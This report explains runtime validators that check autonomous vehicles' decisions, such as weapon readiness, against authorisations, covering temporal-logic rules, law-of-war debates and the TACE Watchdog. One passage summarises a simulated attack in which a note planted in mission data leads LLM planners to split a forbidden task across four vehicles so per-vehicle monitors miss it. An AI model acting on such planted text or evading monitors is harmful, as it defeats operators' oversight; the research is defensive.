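# Checking an autonomous vehicle's decisions in real time with a separate validation system, and alerting its operator

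## What a separate validation system does

An uncrewed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle can carry software, called the mission autonomy, that decides where the vehicle goes next, what it observes and which payload it uses. A separate validation system, or validator, checks each decision during the mission against what the vehicle is allowed to do at that moment. If a decision is not allowed, the validator warns a human operator or blocks the action.

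The validator looks for inappropriate actions, which are actions the vehicle is able to carry out but is not permitted to in the present circumstances. This is narrower than judging whether a decision is good. For example, a vehicle that uses half its fuel patrolling an empty stretch of sea has made a bad decision, but the validator will not report it if the vehicle's orders allow the route.

Control engineers have worked on related devices for decades, often under the name run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists applications from road vehicles and walking robots to spacecraft. In most of them, the checker constrains motion, keeping a machine from hitting something or from leaving the range in which it can fly. Checking whether a vehicle has permission for an action uses the same architecture, but the evidence from collision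 avoidance only partly applies.

In a fictional example, a patrol aircraft carries a camera and a weapon. Its orders let it watch area A for the whole flight. Weapon readiness, the state in which the weapon needs only a release command to fire, requires an authorisation. An authorisation is a recorded permission from a named person for a stated action, place and period. The period here is 120 seconds. At minute 42 the mission autonomy commands readiness, but no authorisation is on record. The command is well formed, and the aircraft can carry it out.

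### From decision to effect

Besser and Göge (2015), in *Platform Autonomy*, an article for a NATO air-power journal, describe a vehicle's autonomy in terms of its own ability to sense, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act. They reserve "automation" for machines that carry out a choice people have already made, such as a cruise missile flying to a target people picked before launch. A validator of mission decisions matters most when the vehicle makes the choice itself.

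On the patrol aircraft, sensors deliver images, position and time, and software turns them into a picture of the situation. The mission autonomy chooses an action and issues it as a command. A controller translates the command into signals for an actuator, such as a motor, valve or switch, which produces the physical effect.

| Link in the chain | What the validator can read at minute 42 | What it can still do |
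|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Position, time, camera data | Compare them with a second source and warn |
| Choice | The proposed action: make the weapon ready | Warn, or refuse to pass the action on |
| Command | The message on its way to the weapon | Hold the message |
| Actuator | A change of state that has begun | Command a return to safe |
| Effect | A weapon that is ready | Report it, and return the weapon to safe if nobody has released it |

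A validator needs only a connection to the vehicle's data to read the chain. To stop a command, it needs that command to pass through it, or through a switch it controls, on the way to the actuator. If a specification says the validator must "monitor and prevent" but connects it only to the data recorder, the validator can only monitor. The last useful place to intervene also depends on whether the effect is reversible. Readiness can be reversed for a while, but a radio transmission can't be reversed once it is sent.

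A convenient time to check a decision is after the system chooses an action but before it commands the vehicle, since nothing has moved yet. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, simulated a surveillance swarm in which a language model turns the commander's intent into a structured action, which a conventional controller then executes. The structured action is a short record with named fields for the action, vehicle, sector and sensor, which a program can test directly. One of their rules closely resembles the one on the patrol aircraft. It reports a violation when a vehicle enters a sensitive zone and no authorisation for that zone appears in a set period beforehand.

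### Testing before the mission, checking during it

A validator, as the term is used here, judges one decision at a time during the mission. In systems engineering, both verification and validation are judgements about a design. Hobbs and colleagues explain that verification means checking whether the builders met the requirements, and validation means checking whether they built the right system for its users. A buyer should make sure that a supplier who offers "validation" means checking individual decisions during the mission.

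Before a mission, testers can try the autonomy in only a small sample of situations, and they have to infer how it will behave in the others. Commercial aviation applies strict safety constraints to any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours. During the mission, a separate validation system can check the autonomy's actual decision in the situation that has come up, without inferring it from other situations.

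A separate validation system can also be much simpler than the software it checks. It can check the rule about the 120-second authorisation using a clock and a trustworthy record, without information about how the autonomy ranks targets or plans routes. The rule also stays the same when the autonomy is updated. Hobbs and colleagues count among the main advantages of run time assurance that the safety argument doesn't get harder to make as the primary controller becomes more complex.

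They also warn that run time assurance adds confidence but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. A controller whose commands the validator has to hold every ten minutes may never break a rule, but it will still fail its mission. The validator also needs its own testing before it flies. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where the developers proved that the monitor's generated code was correct and tested its time and memory use and whether it could crash.

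### Warning, holding and overriding

Some validators only warn. The Langley monitor did: it alerted to dangerous changes of mode before they occurred, for instance a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. In form this is very near to minute 42, a discrete change of state for which a precondition is missing. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes another monitor of this kind, built for an uncrewed aircraft of the German Aerospace Center, which reads the flight data and has no means of influencing the aircraft. A warning can even come with a statistical promise. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents alerts for test pilots in which the chance of failing to warn before a true violation stays below a limit that the user sets. (The promise covers missed detections only. A monitor that sounded all the time would keep it.)

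A system that only warns the operator depends on the operator to act. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and his instructor called three times over the radio, but only the pilot could respond, and he was unconscious. An automatic ground-collision system, which the Air Force had fitted less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

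That system overrode the pilot's control, and overrides come in several forms. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes filtering, which slightly corrects the command; switching, which flies a pre-planned safety manoeuvre and then hands control back; and latched designs, which keep control until a stated condition is met. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the primary controller outputs a desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>, and the checker sends on *u*<sub>act</sub>, which must be safe and otherwise as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as possible. If the patrol aircraft steers towards the edge of area A, a filter can adjust its course slightly, and a latched design can make it circle until the operator releases it.

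A nearest safe command does not exist at minute 42, because making a weapon ready has no slightly smaller version. The natural response to such a command is to hold it, so that it has no effect until the validator has checked it or a person has approved it. Holding this command does little harm because the weapon stays safe, but holding a turn that the aircraft needs to avoid another aircraft could cause a collision. The choice between warning, holding and overriding therefore depends on the particular action and the time available to intervene.

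The F-16 case also makes automatic action look somewhat better than it is. Pilots don't want to fly into the ground, so the system didn't need to determine whose permission counted. Rules about authority, however, have exceptions, and a validator may hold up an action that the commander would have approved at once.

Warning the operator seems to have been developers' default response to violations at run time, though the evidence is thin. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a mid-2019 survey in which 34 people answered a question about how their systems handle such violations. The most common answer was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%) and autonomous action (16%). Respondents could choose several answers, and the percentages for all options add up to roughly 100%, so they are probably shares of all answers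 and not of people.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military autonomy usually use three labels for the human's role. An opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, defines them. With a human in the loop, a system applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without authorisation while a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, no one authorises or supervises the system's actions.

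American policy uses different terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon system semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. An autonomous system is operator-supervised if operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised.

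The match is rough because the labels don't separate what a machine can do from how people use it. Just Security's example is the Altius drone. Anduril, its maker, markets it with an operator on the loop but says the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop even though the hardware is the same.

In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive goes further and argues for dropping the loop language altogether. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop. The official argues that "loop" suggests constant oversight, which even ordinary missiles lack after launch. For example, an operator normally controls the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun in service since 1980, but switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person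 can track. The operator exercises judgement in making the switch, but not in any of the shots that follow. The official wants the armed forces to field more autonomy, and "appropriate" leaves them a great deal of room, but the criticism of the labels holds even if one doesn't share that aim.

The Cipher Brief raises the opposite worry, that a process may still be called validation after it has stopped being a real check. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people validate the results. At that rate, a single reviewer working round the clock would have about 50 seconds to check each one.

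For a validator, a label on the whole vehicle settles very little. Nobody approves each turn of the patrol aircraft, while its weapon may not become ready without a named person's permission. Two plainer terms work action by action. Under consent, an action waits for the operator's approval; under veto, it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Readiness in the example is under consent. The Department of Defense directive has a provision in the same spirit: a weapon system must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input. That is a condition a machine can test. (The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, and as Just Security reports, a White House memorandum has ordered a review of it within 90 days, so a contract that cites its definitions should name the version.)

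### Why decisions go wrong, and which errors a second system catches

The directive's list of causes of failure includes malfunctions, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and situations nobody anticipated. The four sources of failure that matter for the design of a validator are a fault, a cyber-attack, a wrong or missing rule, and a misread situation. Any of these could have caused the command at minute 42.

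Software faults are the strongest reason to have a separate validation system. For example, a coding error might make the autonomy send the readiness command whenever the aircraft changes from transit to loiter. The validator doesn't need to detect the error itself. It checks for an authorisation and holds the command because there is none. The validator must be independent because it would fail if it shared the faulty code or took the authorisation status from the faulty software.

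An attack on the mission autonomy looks much the same from the validator's side, as long as the attacker has not reached the validator or the record of authorisations. In a subtler attack, simulated by Kekatos and colleagues, an adversary plants a note among the mission data that leads the planners to split a forbidden intelligence task among four vehicles. One collects coordinates, another takes images, and so on. Each action is permitted on its own, so the monitor on each vehicle reports no violation, and only a check across the whole group finds the breach. The result depends on the researchers' stated assumption that the attack corrupts the planner but leaves the monitoring path intact.

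Wrong rules are much harder to handle. Suppose the rule for the patrol aircraft omitted the 120-second limit. A permission from minute 30 would still count at minute 42, so the validator would let the command through even though it applied its rules correctly. A second system using the same rules would repeat the mistake. Missing rules do less harm if the validator refuses every action that no rule allows, but it will then also hold some harmless actions that nobody thought to list.

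The validator offers only partial protection when the autonomy misreads a situation, such as by mistaking a fishing boat for a hostile vessel. If nobody has authorised readiness, the validator still holds the command, because its rule does not depend on what the boat is. If somebody has, perhaps because of the same mistake, the command passes. To catch the mistake, the validator would need its own information about its surroundings. This kind of independent check is feasible for single sensors. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* reports that comparing GPS with inertial readings raised 36 alarms in a replayed log of a flight in an enclosed backyard. Comparing position readings cannot establish whether a boat is hostile, so protection against that mistake depends mainly on the person who gives the authorisation and the evidence that person sees.

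## Turning orders and authority into rules a machine can check

A validator can only compare an action with rules that a program can evaluate, but officers write orders for people. A pilot can follow the instruction "Remain well clear of the border", but a program needs a line on a map, a distance and a source for the aircraft's position. Someone has to supply these before the mission, and their choices determine which actions the validator will hold.

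### From an order to a condition

The validation system's rules come from four sources. The mission order sets the task, and the rules of engagement state when and how a force may use its weapons. Charts and airspace orders set the geographic limits. The delegation of authority lists who may approve which action.

The rule writer goes through these sentence by sentence and restates each instruction as a condition on data that the validator can observe. Each rule also needs an owner, who can change it and settle what it means, an expiry, after which it no longer counts, and a response for when the condition fails. For the patrol aircraft, one line from each source might come out like this:

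| Source and wording | Condition the validator tests | Owner | Expiry | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission order: "Observe area A" | The camera points inside area A while it records | Mission commander | End of flight | Warn |
| Rules of engagement: "Weapons safe unless authorised" | The weapon is ready only under an authorisation at most 120 seconds old | Commander with authority over engagements | Next amendment | Hold the command, or return the weapon to safe |
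| Geographic limit: "Remain well clear of the border" | Position is at least 2 km from the line on the current chart | Airspace officer | 06:00 daily | Steer away |
| Delegation: "The duty officer may authorise readiness" | The name on the authorisation matches the current watch list | Headquarters | End of watch | Treat the authorisation as absent |

The rule writer chose the two-kilometre distance, perhaps from the aircraft's turning circle. It isn't in the order, so the owner should approve it. Otherwise, a commander who had 500 metres in mind will find the aircraft turning away from places it should be watching.

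Some instructions depend on a condition that no sensor can measure. For example, the rules of engagement might permit readiness only against a vessel that shows hostile intent. The rule writer can instead require that a named officer has entered a finding of hostile intent for that vessel within the last 120 seconds. A program can easily check for this entry, but the check confirms only that a person made the judgement, not that the judgement was right.

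*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a similar format for AI agents that do office work. Each rule becomes a record with seven fields, filled in here for readiness: who acts (the mission autonomy), the type of action (making the weapon ready), the resource or effect at stake (the weapon), the precondition (a fresh authorisation), the decision (deny the command without one), the evidence the check must leave behind (a signed log entry), and the accountable owner (the commander). The evidence field is worth borrowing because an investigator will want to know which rule the validator applied and to what data. The format has no field for expiry, which a patrol needs because a different person holds authority on each watch.

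### The readiness rule in temporal logic

The full rule for the patrol aircraft has three conditions. Whenever the weapon is ready, a valid authorisation no older than 120 seconds exists, the aircraft is inside area A, and its stance permits engagement. Stance means the vehicle's current phase, such as transit, loiter or landing. (One way to sort such conditions is to ask whether an action is legal, applicable and appropriate.)

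Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what holds at different times. It removes ambiguities that English leaves in, such as whether a withdrawn authorisation still counts as existing. In this notation the rule is:

□ ( *ready* → ( ( ¬*withdrawn* S<sub>≤120</sub> *granted* ) ∧ *inside* ∧ *stance* ) )

- □ means "at every moment of the mission".
- *ready* is true while the weapon is ready.
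- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".
- *granted* is true at the moment an authorisation enters the record, provided that it names this action, area A and a person who holds the authority at that time.
- *withdrawn* is true at the moment someone cancels the authorisation, and ¬ means "not".
- S<sub>≤120</sub> means "since, at most 120 seconds ago". The expression around it is true if an authorisation entered the record within the last 120 seconds and nobody has withdrawn it since.
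- ∧ means "and".
- *inside* is true while the aircraft is inside area A.
- *stance* is true while the current stance permits engagement.

Suppose the validator holds the command at minute 42, as before. The duty officer then studies the camera images and authorises readiness at minute 50.

| Time | *ready* | Age of authorisation | *inside* | *stance* | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42:00 | false | none | true | true | satisfied |
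| 50:00 | false | 0 s | true | true | satisfied |
| 50:20 | true | 20 s | true | true | satisfied |
| 51:50 | true | 110 s | true | true | satisfied |
| 52:05 | true | 125 s | true | true | **violated** |
| 52:10 | false | 130 s | true | true | satisfied |

At 42:00 the weapon is not ready, so the aircraft satisfies the rule without authorisation. At 52:05 the aircraft is doing what it was doing 15 seconds earlier, but the authorisation has expired. No command caused this violation, so a validator that checked only commands would miss it. The validator must also track the time and start returning the weapon to safe early enough to finish by the deadline. If the return takes three seconds, it must start no later than 117 seconds after the grant.

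The formula describes the weapon's state, so it becomes false only when the weapon is already ready without permission. To prevent that, the validator evaluates the part after the arrow when a command to ready the weapon arrives, and holds the command if the result is false. A specification should include checks on both the command and the state.

Because □ covers every moment, a single violation makes the whole formula false for the rest of the mission. A runtime monitor, a program that reads a running system's data and reports violations of a stated property, should therefore report whether the part inside the outer brackets holds at each moment. It should also allow for measurement error by testing the aircraft's position against a boundary moved inwards by at least that error. If the position can be wrong by 15 metres, an aircraft that appears to be 5 metres inside area A may be outside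 it.

### Constraints inside the mission plan

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) at the Naval Postgraduate School in California wrote the constraints into the mission plan itself. They worked mainly on uncrewed underwater vehicles and modelled their control software on a submarine's crew. The lowest of its three layers moves the rudders and diving planes. The middle layer carries out behaviours such as following waypoints and maintains a model of the vehicle's surroundings. The top layer, which corresponds to the commanding officer, chooses the next goal. It works only with logic and receives no positions or times, only whether the last goal succeeded or failed.

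A mission is therefore a branching list of goals. In the team's example, the vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there if the search succeeds, searches area B, meets a second vehicle in area C and goes to a recovery position. If it can't obtain the sample, it goes straight to the recovery position. This mission can unfold in only 18 ways, counting every combination of success and failure, so a person can review them all beforehand. An officer can then approve the orders and accept legal accountability for errors in them. This exhaustive testing works only if the plan has no loops and is reasonably small.

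Brutzman and colleagues examined a wide range of missions and concluded that most ethical decisions in them amount to respecting limits on action. Unlike Ronald Arkin, known for an "ethical governor" for armed robots, they saw no need for a machine that reasons about morality. In their design, constraints attach to goals and must hold before the vehicle starts on a goal and while it works on it. Someone or something must be able to determine whether each constraint is met, and the results for all the constraints on a goal combine into a single yes or no. A violation counts as failure of the goal, so the top layer takes the branch for failure. In a harder case, such as an enemy submarine escaping into a protected marine reserve, the vehicle either aborts the mission or refers the decision to its commanders.

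The team demonstrated the ethical checks only in a text simulator, where a person typed the answers. In one run, the person typed "no" when asked whether an ethical search of area A was possible. The controller moved on to area B, and a second "no" aborted the mission. This confirms that the branching works, but a real vehicle would have to get those answers from its sensors. The team had also run the mission without ethical checks in a physics-based simulation, and it left sea tests for future work.

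Treating a violation as an ordinary failure also hides information. In the original orders, the vehicle goes on to area C whether its search of area B succeeds or fails, so a forbidden search would look the same in the log as a search that found nothing. Brutzman and colleagues suggest adding a third outcome, an ethics failure, to distinguish them. Anyone who specifies a validator should require this, because an operator who sees only "goal failed" won't know that a rule caused the failure. The design also puts the constraints in the same software that runs the mission, so they are not checked independently, as they would be by a separate validator.

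### Which rules belong at run time

Not every rule that can be written down should stop a vehicle in the middle of a mission. Koch gives four conditions for enforcing a rule at run time. The event must be observable before it happens, the rule must be determinate, intervening must be tolerable for the operation, and a review afterwards must come too late. Applied to three rules for the patrol aircraft, they give quite different answers:

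| Condition | No readiness without a fresh authorisation | Photograph all of area A every hour | No attack with excessive civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable beforehand | Yes: the command, clock and record | Partly: a lapse is certain only when the hour is up | No: harm and advantage are forecasts |
| Determinate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolerable to enforce | Yes: the weapon stays safe | No: the validator would have to take over the route | Often, but not against an incoming missile |
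| Too late to review afterwards | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Best place for the rule | Validator holds the command | Warning, then review after the flight | A person decides, and the validator checks for the decision |

The photography rule fails because it requires something to happen. A validator that holds commands can prevent actions, but it can't produce a photograph that the mission autonomy never tried to take. The rule about civilian harm is extremely urgent, but a program can't apply it without someone else's estimates. Koch sends ambiguous, high-impact decisions to a person by default.

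Koch developed these conditions for business software and calls them a heuristic. The worked example is a purchasing agent. Rules that it buy only from approved suppliers and get a person's approval for purchases above €5,000 suit enforcement at run time, but a requirement that it rank suppliers fairly does not. Koch has not tested the method on working systems of any kind, including vehicles, so it is best used as a list of questions for a design review. Koch also notes that such checks work best when designers have already limited what the system can do. For example, if a patrol only needs a camera, leaving the weapon off the vehicle is more reliable than any readiness rule.

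### Distinction and proportionality

The hardest rules to write come from the law of war. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

The rule of distinction, which forbids targeting civilians, is hard to check mainly because the machine must recognise who is a civilian. Brutzman and colleagues say that programmers can build the rule into a vehicle straightforwardly, but they set aside this recognition problem. A validator can check a target's coordinates against a list of hospitals, but it has no similar list for determining whether the man next to the truck is a driver or a fighter. The researchers also describe the concerns behind proportionality as vaguely defined and hard to quantify.

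David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, used to think this ruled out autonomous weapons on land. A commission on drones that he chaired concluded in 2014 that nobody could program such weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. In June 2026 he said in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that advances in AI had changed his mind.

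Omand says that before an attack, a person has to judge whether the target is legitimate, how reliable the intelligence is, what the attack would achieve, how many civilians it would harm, whether there is a less harmful way, and whether there is time to wait. He regards these judgments as trade-offs between competing values. Commanders could assign a weight to each value in advance, and an AI system could apply the weights and log them. If the system gets a decision wrong, the commander who set the weights is accountable, and Omand does not claim that the machine would be a moral agent. He argues that such a log is easier to examine than a decision someone made in three seconds under fire. He also thinks that hypersonic missiles and drone swarms will often leave no time for a person to decide.

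Omand gives no formula, but suppose a commander gives military value a weight of 1 and each expected civilian death a weight of −5, and permits an attack if the total is above zero. The software scores a target building's military value at 8. If it estimates one civilian death, the total is 8 − 5 = 3, and the attack may go ahead. If it estimates two, the total is 8 − 10 = −2, and it may not. A validator can confirm that the weights are the ones the commander signed and that the arithmetic is right, but not whether the building contains one civilian or two, which determines whether the attack is permitted.

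Fixed weights also pose a difficulty. Defence-in-Depth's *AI in defence of uncertainty* (2019) points out that people disagree about whether to seek the greatest good or honour an equal duty of care to everyone, and that their judgement may shift during the action. Omand partly responds by asking for weights that adapt to context under human control. But each change to a weight then needs its own authorisation, and urgent changes face the same shortage of time that led him to automate the decision.

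The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, objects that users of autonomous weapons lose control over the use of force. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know whom or what the weapon will strike, when or where. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, gives an example in the Romanian news report *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern* (Știrile ProTV). A fighter may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. The law then protects that fighter, but the weapon may not register the change.

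In News' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, says that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies. This is an objection of principle that better software would not resolve. He also makes the more practical objection that, in policing, machines can't assess whether force is necessary or whether a less harmful option exists.

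The two sides also disagree about accountability. In a joint appeal in August 2026, the UN and the ICRC warned that these weapons make it harder to establish who is responsible for errors, while Omand expects logged weights to make responsibility easier to trace. In the example above, the log would show that the commander set the weight at 5, but not who is responsible if the software counted one civilian where there were two.

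Omand is right that people can make limits and weights explicit, and that a program can check them. But he offers no data for his prediction that such systems would make fewer errors than people, and he does not explain how the software would obtain reliable estimates of civilian harm. Whatever one thinks of the argument from principle, the lack of a way to get these estimates seems enough to prevent a validator from certifying that an attack is proportionate.

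The validator can check the limits within which a person judged the attack proportionate. The preface to Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, describes a targeting process in which people decide the legal, ethical and operational questions at each stage before anyone deploys the system. Suppose a legal adviser clears an attack on a radar on an empty hillside between 02:00 and 04:00. The validator can check the place and time like any other conditions, but it can check that the hillside is empty only if a sensor can detect people there.

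The ICRC similarly proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. The readiness rule already covers area and duration, and a limit on scale can be a maximum number of engagements. Checking the type of target depends on image-classification software, which can misclassify what it sees. "Situation" is the least definite restriction because it may depend on whether civilians are present.

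People on different sides of the argument agree that the environment also matters. Brutzman and colleagues chose underwater vehicles partly because they operate where there are few civilians. Omand thinks maritime settings pose easier ethical questions than a crowded city, and Gisel considers the risk to civilians limited when a warship defends itself automatically against missiles.

States have not yet agreed on international rules for autonomous weapons. A News reports that in November 2026 a conference on the UN weapons convention gave its expert group two more years to develop an instrument on them, and left open whether it would be legally binding. Existing law applies in the meantime. A rule set should therefore record which versions of the law and national policy it is based on.

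### Conflicting, stale and missing rules

Rules that make sense one at a time can conflict. Suppose the patrol aircraft must stay inside area A and at least a kilometre from civilian aircraft. A light aircraft approaches while the patrol aircraft is 300 metres from the boundary, and every course the patrol aircraft could fly breaks one rule or the other. The operator would see alerts in pairs, or a series of held commands as the mission autonomy tried one alternative after another. The owners should rank the rules beforehand, probably with collision avoidance first. Testers can look for such conflicts by searching combinations of stance, position and traffic for states in which no action passes every rule.

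Stale rules are harder to notice because they can fail without triggering an alert. If headquarters moves the border buffer at noon and the validator still has the morning's version, it may approve a route that is no longer permitted. If headquarters has relaxed the limit instead, the validator will hold actions the commander believes are allowed, and the operator will report a malfunction. Giving every rule an expiry time exposes the problem, provided the validator reports "rule expired" as a separate result.

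The reason for an authorisation can disappear before it expires, and a timer cannot detect this. In Gisel's example, the fighter might surrender 40 seconds into a 120-second authorisation. The readiness rule would stay satisfied for another 80 seconds unless someone saw the surrender and withdrew permission, and the withdrawal reached the aircraft. A shorter authorisation period reduces this risk, but the officer must renew it more often, perhaps with less thought each time.

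How a missing rule comes to light depends on the validator's default. If the validator allows any action that no rule forbids, the gap stays hidden until somebody notices the action itself. If it refuses unlisted actions, the operator sees a hold, for instance when the vehicle tries to switch to a backup radio. Holds are useful in rehearsals because each one reveals a gap while the owner has time to fill it. During a mission, the operator may be tempted to approve everything marked "no rule", including the occasional action that should have been forbidden.

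## Keeping the validator independent of the vehicle it checks

Good rules don't help if the validator applies them to false data. The patrol aircraft's validator therefore needs its own copy of the authorisation record, delivered by a route the mission autonomy can't write to.

### When two checks fail together

Suppose the mission autonomy has an internal check for authorisations, the validator adds another, and each misses 1 in 100 inappropriate actions. The chance that both miss the same action is the product of these rates, 1 in 10,000, only if the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely.

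Now suppose a tenth of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as an outdated watch list that both load. Out of 10,000 inappropriate actions, each checker misses 100. Both miss the same 10 because of the watch list. Each misses another 90 for its own reasons, and by chance about 90 × 90 / 10,000 = 0.81 of these are the same actions. Together the checkers miss about 10.8 actions in 10,000, or 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times the rate if their misses were independent.

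Nearly all of these joint misses come from the shared cause. Halving the validator's separate misses from 90 to 45 would reduce the total only to about 10.4, while halving the shared misses from 10 to 5 would reduce it to about 5.8. A supplier who multiplies two miss rates should therefore have to show why the failures are independent.

### What to separate

Each kind of separation removes a particular shared failure, but usually leaves another one behind:

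| Separate item | Shared failure it removes | What can still affect both |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One wrong position reading misleads both systems | Jamming or spoofing, if both rely on satellite navigation |
| Processor | A crash or overload in the autonomy also stops the validator | A design flaw, if both computers are the same model |
| Power | One blown fuse shuts down both systems | Fire or impact damage |
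| Communications | A failure of the vehicle's radio also cuts off the warnings | A hill between the vehicle and both ground antennas |
| Software | One bug causes both the wrong decision and its approval | A map or code library that both programs load |
| Development team | One misreading of an order goes into both programs | An order that is itself wrong |

The orders are the hardest item to separate, because the mission autonomy and the validator are supposed to follow the same ones. But two teams can interpret the orders separately and compare the results. If one team reads "area A" as including its boundary and the other doesn't, the mismatch will show up in rehearsal, and the commander can settle it.

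### The TACE Watchdog

Engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments), a system with several of these separations. It is designed to let test ranges fly unpredictable autonomous vehicles safely, so its rules are mainly about motion rather than permission. A component called the Watchdog checks the vehicle.

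Johns Hopkins University's 2016 patent, *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, describes the Watchdog as part of a payload added to the vehicle. The payload has its own processor, navigation sensors and radio link to a separate base station. In one version, the Watchdog relies only on its own sensors' readings to determine whether to take over, so an error in the vehicle's navigation can't hide a breach. The patent's claims do not include a separate power supply, so a buyer who wants one would have to specify it.

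Before a test, staff define limits on where and when the vehicle may go and how it may operate, and a response to each violation. The base station checks the limits and responses for consistency before uploading them. During the flight, the Watchdog compares the vehicle's position and actions with the limits and reports its status to the base station, including the remaining safety margin.

If the vehicle violates a limit, the Watchdog can inform the test staff, inform the vehicle or take control. In one arrangement, it first checks whether the vehicle carries out the response the staff defined, and takes over only if it doesn't. This would work for a vehicle that is drifting off course, but not for an unauthorised command to ready a weapon, because the weapon would be ready before the Watchdog took over. If every radio link fails, the Watchdog keeps enforcing the limits from on board the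 vehicle. Staff can also set the loss of the link to trigger a response.

*Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) describes how the Watchdog sits between the mission autonomy and the autopilot and controls which software can command the autopilot. When an aircraft crosses the range boundary, the Watchdog alerts pilots and safety officers, disconnects the autonomy and connects a path planner that flies the aircraft back inside. The aircraft then loiters until the test directors resume the test.

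The Watchdog's original logic came from software that managed faults on NASA spacecraft and assumed one fault at a time. But an aircraft on a test range can cross a boundary while too close to another aircraft. Lowman and Van Besien therefore tried a new structure in which several states can be active at once and the most urgent one determines the response. Each state is active only while its condition, such as "the aircraft is outside the boundary", is true.

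In an early simulation, no state's condition was true, so the Watchdog gave no response and the simulated aircraft drifted. Separate hardware would not have prevented this, because the error was in the Watchdog's rules. The researchers proposed automatically translating each set of rules into logic and proving that at least one state is always active.

The version of TACE that flew may have been less independent than the one in the patent. In *Taming the Terminator* (2018), Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues write that the Watchdog detects violations from the test vehicle's telemetry. Their diagram includes a backup guidance and navigation unit, but if the Watchdog relies on the vehicle's telemetry, any error in that telemetry will also affect its checks. For tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the team did run the autonomy and the Watchdog on two separate Raspberry Pi computers, so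 that a malfunction in the autonomy couldn't disable the Watchdog.

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) also lists separate radios, a 2.4 GHz radio for TACE and a 900 MHz modem for the autopilot. TACE sends safety messages before sensor data and status reports, so an emergency stop waits for at most one other message to finish, even when the link is too slow for all the traffic.

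TACE's payload can also feed simulated vehicles and sensor readings to the autonomy to test how it reacts. This is useful on a test range, but designers should leave the function out of an operational validator, because a faulty or compromised validator could mislead the autonomy through the same connection during a real mission.

### What the flights showed

Scheidt and colleagues tested TACE on a small fixed-wing aircraft at the Army's Aberdeen test centre in Maryland. They designed scenarios to make the autonomy break rules about forbidden areas, distance from other vehicles and maximum bank angle. They report that the on-board system could prevent unsafe actions and call the result "guaranteed safe testing". But they don't give the number of attempts or failures, so we can't calculate a miss rate.

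Lutz and colleagues report ten scenarios at Edwards with the Lynx, a small hand-launched aircraft. In one, two Lynxes searched for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close. The Watchdog intervened, and both aircraft broke off and flew to different loiter points. Other scenarios involved a lost link, a boundary and limits such as the maximum bank angle. The team concluded that TACE had reached technology readiness level 6, which means a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. But ten scenarios are too few to establish a miss rate as low as 1 in 100. At 95% confidence, that would take about 300 independent trials without a miss.

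Later flights used faster and larger aircraft. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) reports a three-day Lynx test in February 2019 in which TACE turned the aircraft back as it approached a virtual border. That July, a team at Edwards flew TACE on a jet about 12 feet long that could reach about 250 knots, compared with 30 knots for the aircraft in the earlier test. *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* (Casem, 2019) describes a plan to let the jet fly itself out of bounds so that TACE would take over, but doesn't report how often TACE succeeded.

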